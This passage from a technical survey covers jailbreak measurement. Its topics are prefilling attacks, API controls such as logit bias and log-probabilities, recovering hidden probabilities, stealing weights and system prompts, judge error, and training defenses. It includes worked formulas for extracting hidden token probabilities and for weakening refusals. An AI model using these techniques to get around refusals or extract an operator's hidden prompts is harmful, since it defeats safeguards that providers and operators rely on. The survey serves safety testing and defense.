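Supplied text can also steer a model back toward safety. The method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety scorer to monitor a model's reasoning and inserts a short reminder when the score falls too low. On six models that process both images and text, intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. For one of them, LlamaV-o1, attack success fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a math test stayed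 almost the same, at 65.0% compared with 65.2%. This defense only works when defenders control the generation, because someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the reminder out.

### How much of the success is useful help?

A compliant opening doesn't show what the rest of the answer will contain. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated jailbreaks' success compared with human ratings, partly because attacks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. The paper's own judge, whose instructions are reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, determines whether the model refused and then rates how convincing and how specific the answer is. The judge doesn't have to check the facts for either rating, and it is instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt.

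The FAR.AI results show what a stricter standard changes. Each figure below uses five attempts per request. Figures with openings use the best type of opening for that judge, and figures without openings use the best of 23 groups of five plain attempts.

| Model | Opening | Qwen3Guard: harmful | GPT-OSS-Safeguard: at least 4 of 5 | Both, on the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | no | 86.0% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
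| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | yes | 100% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | no | 52.0% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | yes | 97.8% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | no | 69.8% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | yes | 99.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | no | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | yes | 97.2% | 87.7% | 32.4% |

For the first three models, about nine-tenths of the successes with openings still count under the strict standard. Most of the apparent successes without openings do not, so a lenient judge would understate how much prefilling matters.

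Qwen3-Next Thinking is the exception. It ranks with the vulnerable models under either judge alone and appears resistant only when both must flag the same answer. Part of the gap could arise because the most effective type of opening differs between the judges, but they also disagree when all types count. Separately, they flagged answers to 95.5% and 100% of the requests, while both flagged the same answer for 75.4%. Determining whether this model really resists prefilling would require reading a sample of the disputed answers. An opening tailored to the model raised the best strict result from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when it also cut the reasoning short.

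Struppek and colleagues also compared the prefilled answers with those from "uncensored" copies of the same models, made by editing the weights. Judging on clarity, completeness and depth, GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer higher in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the uncensored copy's answer higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs. Prefilling the Qwen3-Next models therefore tends to produce worse answers by these criteria than editing their weights, though it takes far less work.

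Prefilling can also make a model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.2% on a set of math problems without prefilling. When the opening made it skip its reasoning, its score usually fell by 10 to 54 points, depending on the type of opening. The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, lowered the score by only 4.8 points, and Qwen3-Next lost little with most types. Performance would probably drop less on requests that depend mainly on recalling facts.

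Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be correct, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. But the test requests were mostly general and needed little reasoning, so the success rates may not apply to specialized technical problems, where a plausible answer is much more likely to be wrong.

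## What risks come from the sampling controls and probabilities an API exposes?

Customers can prefill a hosted model's answer only if the provider's API allows it. An API may also let them set the temperature, request several answers at once, change the scores of specific tokens, enforce an output format or read the model's probabilities. Some of these controls can weaken a refusal directly. The probabilities can also reveal details about the model or its instructions that the provider or operator wanted to keep private.

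### What each control lets a user do

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference defines most of these controls, though support differs between models. Temperature can range from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0 to 1. The experiments on open-weight models suggest that a customer using these ranges can make refusals less consistent but can't reliably make a typical answer much more harmful.

The parameter n lets a user request up to 128 answers to the same input in one call. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a call for 128 answers has a 72% chance of returning at least one harmful answer. Making 128 separate calls carries the same risk, so removing n only makes repeated sampling less convenient.

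Logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. At T = 1, a bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b. In the earlier two-token example, where "refuse" has 99% and "comply" has 1%, a bias of about 4.6 on "comply" makes the two equally likely. Unlike temperature, logit bias can change which token is most likely, so it can change an answer even under greedy decoding. According to OpenAI, a bias near −100 should ban a token, and a bias near 100 should force the model to select it.

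Real refusals are harder to suppress than this example suggests, because a model can decline in many ways, as Qwen2.5-7B did at high temperatures. A bias also applies throughout the answer, so banning common words can spoil the text.

An enforced output format works like a logit bias that changes at every step. The software excludes every token that would break the required structure and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a developer requires a bare number, the model can't write a refusal as a sentence, and the probability of that sentence goes to the numbers. OpenAI's message format has a separate field for refusals, so a refusal doesn't have to fit the developer's structure. Forced tool use creates a similar problem because the model must call a tool instead of replying in text. A format can also fix some of the words in an answer, so an API that rejects prefilled turns may still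 give users some of the control that prefilling would.

Log-probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer, without changing the one it gives. Estimating a 1-in-1,000 chance of a compliant first token to within about 10% by sampling takes roughly 100,000 answers. If the token is among those the API returns, a single call gives its probability. An attacker could use this to choose which requests to pursue, and a safety tester could use it to find weak refusals. The probability covers only the first token, though, and the rest of the answer may still be harmless.

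### Recovering a probability that the API hides

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position. A customer who can also set a logit bias may be able to work out the probability of a token that isn't on the list. Suppose the hidden token has probability p. The customer adds a known bias b, which lifts the token onto the list, and the API returns a probability of q. At T = 1,

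p / (1 − p) = e^(−b) × q / (1 − q)

If b is 10 and q is 25%, the odds with the bias are 1 to 3. Dividing by e^10, which is about 22,000, gives odds of about 1 to 66,000, so p is about 0.0015%. Repeating this for other tokens recovers the whole distribution. The method fails if the API returns the probabilities from before it applied the bias.

Logit bias can also leak information when the API returns no probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a token appears once its bias exceeds the gap between its logit and the highest one. By halving the range of possible gaps with each request, a customer can measure a gap of up to 100 to within 0.01 in 14 requests.

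### What researchers recovered in 2024

A model's last layer takes a list of d internal numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Every set of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If d were 2, the logits for two different prompts would normally be enough to reproduce those for any third prompt as a weighted sum. An outsider can find d by collecting outputs until new ones are all weighted sums of earlier ones. (Log-probabilities differ from logits by one constant per output, which is easy to correct for.)

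In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this property to estimate, with less than $1,000 of queries, that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden state of about 4,096 numbers.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the entire final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada (hidden size 1,024) and babbage (2,048), for under $20. The recovered matrices may differ from the originals in their internal coordinates, but only in ways that don't affect the outputs. They also found the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

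These prices and results are out of date. OpenAI's reference lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI didn't mention the attacks when it announced that limit. The leak was mainly a commercial problem, since the final matrix alone isn't enough to run the model or remove its refusals.

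### Hidden prompts

Probabilities can also reveal text that the user isn't supposed to see, such as an operator's system prompt. That prompt may list what the model should decline, and a user who knows the rules can look for gaps in them.

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the first model's next-token probabilities. It compared access to the full distribution, to the probabilities of the most likely tokens, to the probability of one requested token at a time, and to the text alone. Even with the text alone, the distribution could be recovered well enough to reconstruct the prompt, given enough queries.

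*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) combines probabilities from several generation steps. Because the logits are always weighted sums of the same d columns, the method can compress each full distribution without losing information, which lets the second model use much more of the output. The method also performed strongly on hidden system messages, which are a harder target. The paper concludes that next-token probabilities are considerably more vulnerable to this kind of attack than researchers had thought.

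*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers two attackers who see only a model's text output. One sees a single answer to someone else's prompt, and the other queries a service many times to reconstruct its system prompt. Both could still attempt their attacks if the API hid log-probabilities.

### What providers allow in late 2026

The largest providers have recently removed many of these controls from new models:

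| Model | Launched | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | ignores temperature, top-p and top-k; rejects prefilled turns |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no custom temperature or top-p; no log-probabilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | reject forced tool use |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | can reject temperature, top-p, top-k and prefilled turns |

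OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the limits on GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 there in November without stating whether the new models accept the controls. Some limits predate GPT-6 Astra. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, but reports still getting some from GPT-5.1. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that some reasoning models accept temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer that option.

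Anthropic introduced its limits over several model releases. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) record that Claude Opus 4.1, at its launch in August 2025, did not allow requests to set both temperature and top-p. A copy of a *Model Migration Guide* for Claude lists prefilled turns as an error on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as ignored on Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the limits on the 5.5 models but give no reason for those on sampling and prefilling.

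According to those notes, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack Anthropic's watermark for AI-generated text if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for removing the settings from later models. Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November, also returns an error if a customer edits an earlier part of the conversation and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

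Google applies its limits to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. Future generations will return an error for the sampling settings instead of ignoring them. Google recommends clear system instructions for more consistent answers, and system instructions or structured outputs in place of prefilling. It doesn't state a safety motive. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists the defaults as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, which customers now can't change. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* adds that the next model returns an error if a customer requests several answers in one call. According to its 2025 documentation, Google Cloud's API returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, but the Gemini 3.6 Flash page lists them as neither supported nor removed.

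An API that ignores a sampling setting is worse for safety testing than one that rejects it. A tester who requests temperature 0 and gets no error may report results as greedy decoding when they came from sampling at temperature 1.0.

Hosts of open-weight models can allow a much wider range of sampling settings. EmpirioLabs lets users set top-p, min-p and a temperature from 0 to 2 for Gemma 4 E4B. In Howard and colleagues' study, sampling ten answers per request at temperatures in this range was enough to break many of the refusals the model gave under greedy decoding. Ten answers would cost $0.30 at EmpirioLabs' listed price of $0.03 per message. The host's truncation settings may differ from the study's, so the results could differ too.

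### The case for keeping the controls

The fullest public objection to Google's changes is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a forum post by an anonymous developer. The developer argues that researchers need exact sampling settings to reproduce results, and that safety researchers need to test models at different temperatures to find where safeguards fail. The post also lists ordinary uses for prefilling, such as continuing a text from an exact point or keeping a fixed output format for screen readers.

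The developer assumes that Google acted for safety reasons, but Google hasn't said so. The post also claims that every major competitor still offered full control over sampling, which conflicts with OpenRouter's account of Claude Opus 4.7. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on either claim. Larsen's comparison of temperatures and Jones and colleagues' forecasts from log-probabilities would both be impossible on a model that hides these controls.

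Fixing a model's temperature at 1.0 can also make it less safe, because operators can't choose greedy decoding, which is safer for requests the model usually refuses. Greedy decoding made labels more consistent in Larsen's test, and in Hughes and colleagues' test, repeating a request word for word gained little under it.

Developers can also use log-probabilities to check calibration, which is whether answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, and to see where an unexpected answer became likely. The leaks have legitimate uses too. Finlayson and colleagues show that outsiders can use them to detect certain kinds of model update and to identify which model produced an output. This would help a customer who suspects that a provider has changed a model without saying so. Nazir and colleagues likewise list accountability among the implications of recovering hidden prompts.

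### Partial remedies

A provider could return fewer probabilities or round them, but rounding does little if customers can also set a logit bias. In the example above, the hidden token's 0.0015% would round to 0%. With a bias of 10, the API would return 25%, so the unrounded value would lie between 24.5 and 25.5%, which is enough to recover the original probability to within about 3%.

An API that returns scores for fewer tokens still leaks information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' highest logits to predict attributes the query hadn't asked about. With 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model, the classifiers had about as much to work with as when they tracked the top two logits through every layer. With only the top 20, as in a standard API, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, even with as few as 100 data points. Accuracy can be above chance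 and still be low, so a shorter list probably gives some protection.

Limits on combined use are more precise. An API could accept logit bias or a request for log-probabilities, but not both in the same request, or it could return the probabilities from before the bias is applied. Either change would block the calculation above while keeping log-probabilities available for calibration and debugging. Neither would stop the halving method, which needs only logit bias and greedy decoding. Removing greedy decoding would slow that method, because the customer would have to sample repeatedly to see which token is more likely. Providers can enforce limits on combinations, as Anthropic did for temperature and top-p in Opus 4.1.

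None of these measures stops a user from sending the same request again, a problem that account monitoring addresses more directly. OpenAI's API accepts an identifier for each end user to help detect people who break its usage policies, and in October 2026 Anthropic introduced profiles that let it restrict one end customer without cutting off the whole organization. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in its biology category, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. It says it chose categories where it measures few false positives for these charges.

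Vetted access could preserve outside testing after a provider closes the controls to the public. Providers already restrict whole models this way. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind to approved life-sciences organizations and has a separate approval process for its specialized cybersecurity models, and Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organizations. These programs control access to capabilities, and log-probabilities and custom sampling for researchers are not part of what was announced. A program for safety testers would need to provide both on the same model version that the public uses.

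The anonymous developer's looser proposal would give any verified, paying customer monitored prefilling and the full range of temperatures, on the grounds that billing details create accountability. But billing details identify a customer; they don't show what the customer intends to do. Vetting researchers individually is stricter, but it lets the provider choose who tests its model, and researchers without access can't repeat the results.

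## How should a safety test handle decoding settings and chance?

A tester with full access to a model still has to choose the decoding settings, the number of answers per request and the judge. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, says benchmarks usually sample one answer per request, often at temperature 0. One answer can miss failures that appear when users ask again. Sampling many answers can catch these failures, but it also gives the judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake.

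### What one greedy answer misses

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both as written and under automated attacks. Two of the models had added defenses. One was a Llama 3 8B trained with Circuit Breakers, a method meant to interrupt harmful answers. The other was the Llama 2 7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal partway through an answer. An answer counted as harmful if a StrongREJECT judge scored it above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. The attack columns below are for GCG, which optimizes text added to the request.

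| Model | Plain request, greedy | Plain request, 1,000 answers at T = 1.0 | Attack, 1 answer | Attack, 50 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 51% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 71% | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 1% | 13% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeper safety training | 0% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

The defended models did much better than the others, but their ASR also rose with more answers. When Beyer and colleagues held total compute constant, sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points. The increases in the table reach 55 points because the extra answers there use additional compute.

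The increase comes from the number of attempts. Across all the experiments, the attacker succeeded with 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063). So one greedy answer is, on average, a fair guide to what happens when a user asks once, though not when the user keeps asking.

Sampling more answers can also change which model looks safer. Under the attack in the table, Gemma had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 with one answer and a higher rate with 50. Those gaps of 7 and 8 points are small for a test of 100 requests, but the same reversal appeared when the attack ran for a fixed 250 steps on each model. In that test, Gemma's rate was 20% and Llama's was 37% with one answer, compared with 87% and 79% with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe failures. The models' order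 didn't reverse under any of the other four attacks.

A very high temperature doesn't give the worst case either. Without attack text or truncation, Llama 3.1's attack success rate over 1,000 answers peaked near T = 1.0 and fell sharply at higher temperatures as the text became incoherent.

### Measuring the whole distribution

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose sampling many answers and stating an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence. Their main application is unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. They report that models that seemed to have forgotten the information under greedy decoding still revealed it when sampled, and that greedy tests of safety-trained models were similarly misleading.

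With a yes-or-no judge, the tester needs only the number of answers, n, and the number of harmful ones, S. The upper limit on the request's elicitation probability is

B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B is the quantile of a Beta distribution and α is the accepted risk of error. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. At α = 0.05, the limit after 100 answers is 3.0% if none was harmful, 4.7% if one was, and 6.2% if two were. The first of these matches the 3/n rule for clean tests.

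Some judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead. The chance that an answer scores above a threshold x is then at most

(share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

At n = 100 and α = 0.05, the added margin is 12.2 percentage points. This limit holds for every threshold at once, but it is too loose for rare failures. When all 100 answers fall below the threshold, the upper limit on the failure rate is 12.2%, compared with 3.0% for the yes-or-no version. Testers who can fix a threshold in advance should use the yes-or-no version.

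Scholten and colleagues suggest using a single number during development, the mean harm score plus twice the standard deviation of the scores. A model that scores 0.2 on every answer gets 0.20. A model that scores 1 on one answer in 100 and 0 on the rest gets 0.21, although its mean is 20 times lower.

Each guarantee covers only one request. In a test of 100 requests, up to five of the 95% limits could be wrong on average. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, the tester can set α to 0.0005 for each request, which raises the limit after 100 clean answers from 3.0% to 7.3%.

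### Stress testing by repetition

Reliability engineers put devices under stress to make hidden faults show up sooner. Broadwater applies this idea to language models in Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. The tester sends the same request many times at fixed settings, treats each answer as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and estimates that chance from the share of answers that fail.

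Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 requests from the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each request got 100 answers at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In a benchmark-style comparison test with three answers at temperature 0, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. With 100 answers at the same temperature, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

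The size of the difference depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failure means | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no explicit refusal, or garbled | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were garbled text. The judge labeled most of Gemma's failures as answers without an explicit refusal. It had to use that label even for safe answers if they didn't clearly decline a harmful request.

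The number of repeated answers can't explain why the benchmark scores were so close to perfect. Using three answers instead of 100 makes the estimated failure rate noisier, but not lower on average. Broadwater's scoring gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a missing refusal and 0 for anything else. Applying it to the labels from the 100-answer test would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Both tests used the same requests and temperature, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring.

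Repeating requests does show which ones fail some of the time. If a request fails 5% of the time, three answers will contain no failures in 86% of tests, and 100 answers will contain none in 0.6%. For all four models, more requests had at least one failure after repetition.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper, reports up to twofold differences in failure rate between models with similar benchmark scores. It also reports that failures increase with temperature. The longer paper, which used the same requests and number of answers at each temperature, found little change in failure rate for three of the models between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to 3%.

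Broadwater found that estimates settle after 20 to 50 answers per request. That is enough to detect common failures, but a request that draws an unsafe answer 1% of the time would still get only safe answers in 61% of 50-answer tests. For the models tested, Broadwater puts the cost of 50 answers to each of 225 requests at about $0.95 per model, including judging, compared with $0.06 for three answers each.

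### When the judge's mistakes add up

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an experiment from 2026 in which Llama 2 7B Chat answered 50 unchanged AdvBench requests 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, none of the three automated judges had found a success. With 100, they disagreed widely:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword list: no refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
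| Classifier from Huang and colleagues' 2023 work | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The manual figure is subjective, so it isn't a reliable true rate, but the reviewer largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases the judge had counted as successes. A rise from zero to about half of the requests is still serious. The 80% also suggests that the classifier may have inflated the original results of the generation-exploitation attack.

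Even a fairly accurate judge can produce large errors when a test samples many answers per request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, with independent errors. If the test samples 100 answers per request, the chance that the judge flags none of them is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so 63.4% of requests would have at least one flagged answer and count as successful attacks. This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of p.

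| False-positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With 100 answers per request, keeping false successes below 5% of requests would require a judge that wrongly flags only about 1 in 2,000 safe answers. To confirm a rate that low, the judge would have to make no errors on around 6,000 hand-labeled safe answers. Checking the flagged answers by hand takes much less work, especially if the check focuses on requests that count as successes because of a single flagged answer.

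A judge's errors may also cluster on particular requests, for example if a model declines one request in an unusual way every time. The false successes then fall on fewer requests. Requiring two or three flagged answers also works less well as a remedy, because the judge will repeat its mistake on the same request.

Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful. When the judge had flagged only one of the sampled answers to a request, the flag was correct 54% of the time. For greedy answers the paper reports 59%, although its corrected success rates imply about 79%. After correction for the judge's errors, the GCG attack's success rate on Gemma was 70% with 50 answers per request and 20% with one, so sampling more answers still raised the success rate. But the 70% depends on many requests having several flagged answers, at least one of which is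 likely to be harmful. If the judge's errors tend to fall on the same requests, the true rate is lower.

For an average rate, the tester can correct for a judge's known errors. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f its false-positive rate. The judge then flags a share of ta + f(1 − a), which gives

a = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

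If a judge flags 2% of answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the true share of harmful answers is about 1.1%. That estimate rises to 1.7% if the judge wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe answers, and falls to 0.6% if it wrongly flags 1.5%. When failures are rare, a small uncertainty about the judge's error rate can affect the estimate more than the number of answers tested.

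### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

Answers at temperature 0 can change between runs because a server's batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

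Such differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change an answer when two words are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny change can reverse which word is more likely, and everything after that word may then differ. In an experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt under greedy decoding, both alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, its answer differed from token 58 onward. In the other three batches, its answer was the same as when it ran alone.

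Sending one request at a time doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences to caching. When a server reuses its earlier work on the start of a text, it processes a different number of tokens in one pass. API users have even less control. *Quantamination* (2026) reports that 20 identical prompts sent through OpenRouter at temperature 0 returned varying log-probabilities. It adds that providers may apply their own sampling rules, so a user can't be sure that temperature 0 means greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may also update the model without changing its name.

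Batching seems to have only a small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared answers to the same requests under different batch conditions at temperature 0. In a first study of three small models, Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when a model reworded its refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a larger study of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse (159 versus 81).

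Kadadekar also used vLLM to rerun 55 cases in which the label had appeared to change. The label changed again in 22 cases with the standard software, and in none with a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's version of such a mode produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but cut throughput by about 61.5%.

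Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs, but Joshi and colleagues' weaker standard of distributional reproducibility is more useful for a safety test. It requires the frequency of each kind of answer to stay about the same when the test is repeated, even if the texts differ. Repeated answers at temperature 0 are a poor way to estimate those frequencies because most may be identical. Treating them as independent trials, as Broadwater does, can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

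### What published results report

HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide shared requests and evaluation tools, but researchers use them with very different settings, so a benchmark's name doesn't show how many attempts a result allowed. For each HarmBench request, Larsen drew 20 answers, Beyer and colleagues up to 1,000, and Hughes and colleagues up to 10,000. Howard and colleagues used JailbreakBench requests with ten answers at each temperature.

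Beyer and colleagues also surveyed how papers on attacks count success. Some give the attacker one greedy answer, and others allow up to 10,000 attempts and count the attack as successful if any of them works. HarmBench's result for human-written jailbreaks is an average over 114 single answers, which isn't comparable with either. The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack on Vicuna had a success rate of 64% and another had 32%. After a change to the attempts each was allowed, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%.

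Neither that survey nor Broadwater's account of benchmark practice covers the system cards that leading developers publish with new models, so they don't establish which settings and how many attempts produced the refusal rates in the 2026 cards. They also don't establish JailbreakBench's default settings. A refusal rate reported without the temperature, system prompt and number of answers can't be compared reliably with another developer's, and it doesn't show how the model responds to a user who retries.

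### A protocol for testing

A practical test can measure the deployed configuration closely and check a few others with fewer answers. The numbers below suit a test of a few hundred requests:

| Configuration | Answers per request | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment defaults | 100 | the risk in normal use |
| Greedy decoding | 5 | a control, comparable with older results |
| T = 1.0, no truncation | 20 | the model's own probabilities |
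| Highest temperature users can set | 20 | the edge of what users can reach |
| Defaults without the system prompt | 20 | how much refusals depend on the prompt |

For an open-weight model, the tester should add runs without the chat template and runs that begin the model's answer with a compliant opening. The tester should also add the runs with a compliant opening for an API that accepts prefilled answers. With 300 requests, the five configurations in the table produce 49,500 answers. These would cost about $4 at Broadwater's prices, and much more for an expensive model.

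1. **Choose the requests.** Include harmless requests that look dangerous, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. If the test includes attacks, give the unmodified requests the same number of attempts.
2. **Use the deployed system.** Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact software and batch settings that will serve users. Check that repeated answers actually differ when the temperature is above 0.
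3. **Draw all the planned answers.** Stopping at the first harmful one inflates the estimated rate. If the true rate is 10%, dividing one success by the number of attempts gives 26% on average.
4. **Report a rate for every request,** with a Clopper–Pearson interval. For the average over the test set, resample whole requests to get the interval, since answers to the same request aren't independent evidence about other requests.
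5. **Report ASR at several values of N,** such as 1, 10 and 100, from the same stored answers. Label any figure for a larger N as a forecast.
6. **Validate the judge.** It needs separate labels for refusals, harmless non-refusals, harmful answers and garbled text. People should label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each configuration, and check every request that counts as a success because of only one or two flags. Judges that run at temperature 0 can vary too, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, so some answers should go through the judge twice.

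Suppose a test has 200 requests with 100 answers each. The judge flags no answers for 180 requests, one answer each for 12 requests, and several answers each for the other eight. Human reviewers confirm seven of the 12 single flags, and 200 harmful answers across the other eight requests, with at least one for each request. The confirmed ASR@100 is then 15 out of 200, or 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12%. Without the manual check, it would have been 10%. ASR@1 is 207 out of 20,000, or about 1%, so a test with one answer per request would have found about two harmful answers.

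The published record should let someone else repeat the test. It needs the following:

- the model version, numerical precision, chat template and system prompt
- the temperature, truncation rules and their order, seeds and maximum answer length
- the inference software and its version, the hardware and the batch settings, or the provider and dates for an API
- any supplied opening, and any filter outside the model
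- the judge's version, instructions, settings and success threshold
- the label for every answer, with the answers themselves available to vetted researchers if they are too dangerous to publish

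## Can training make refusals hold under every decoding setting?

A developer who finds failures by sampling many answers can then train the model to avoid them. For an open-weight model, training is nearly the only option, because the user can switch off any safeguard outside the weights, including refusal-gated decoding. Training lowered the rate of harmful answers in every study below, often by a factor of ten or more, but most of the studies cover only some of the settings that a user can change.

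### Training on answers from many settings

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published their attack along with a remedy, which is to generate the training answers under many decoding settings instead of one. This addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning, which corrects only the answers that the model produces during training. A harmful opening with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1 will usually not appear in 1,000 training answers sampled at that temperature. By the two-token formula, its probability at T = 2 is about 1%, so 1,000 answers sampled at T = 2 would contain about ten examples to train against. In a real model, some of those answers would be garbled, and the failures at T = 2 may differ from those users see at T = 1.

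Later work has studied the attack far more than this remedy, so there is little evidence on how well the remedy works for newer models. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) cited the attack but left protection that holds under any sampling algorithm to future work.

### Teaching a model to turn back

A second approach accepts that sampling will sometimes produce a bad opening and trains the model to recover from it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples that each contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the cases k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed these with harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, and minimized

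−0.2 log π(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) − 0.8 log π(earlier answer | harmless request)

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to leave them behind and doesn't learn to write them.

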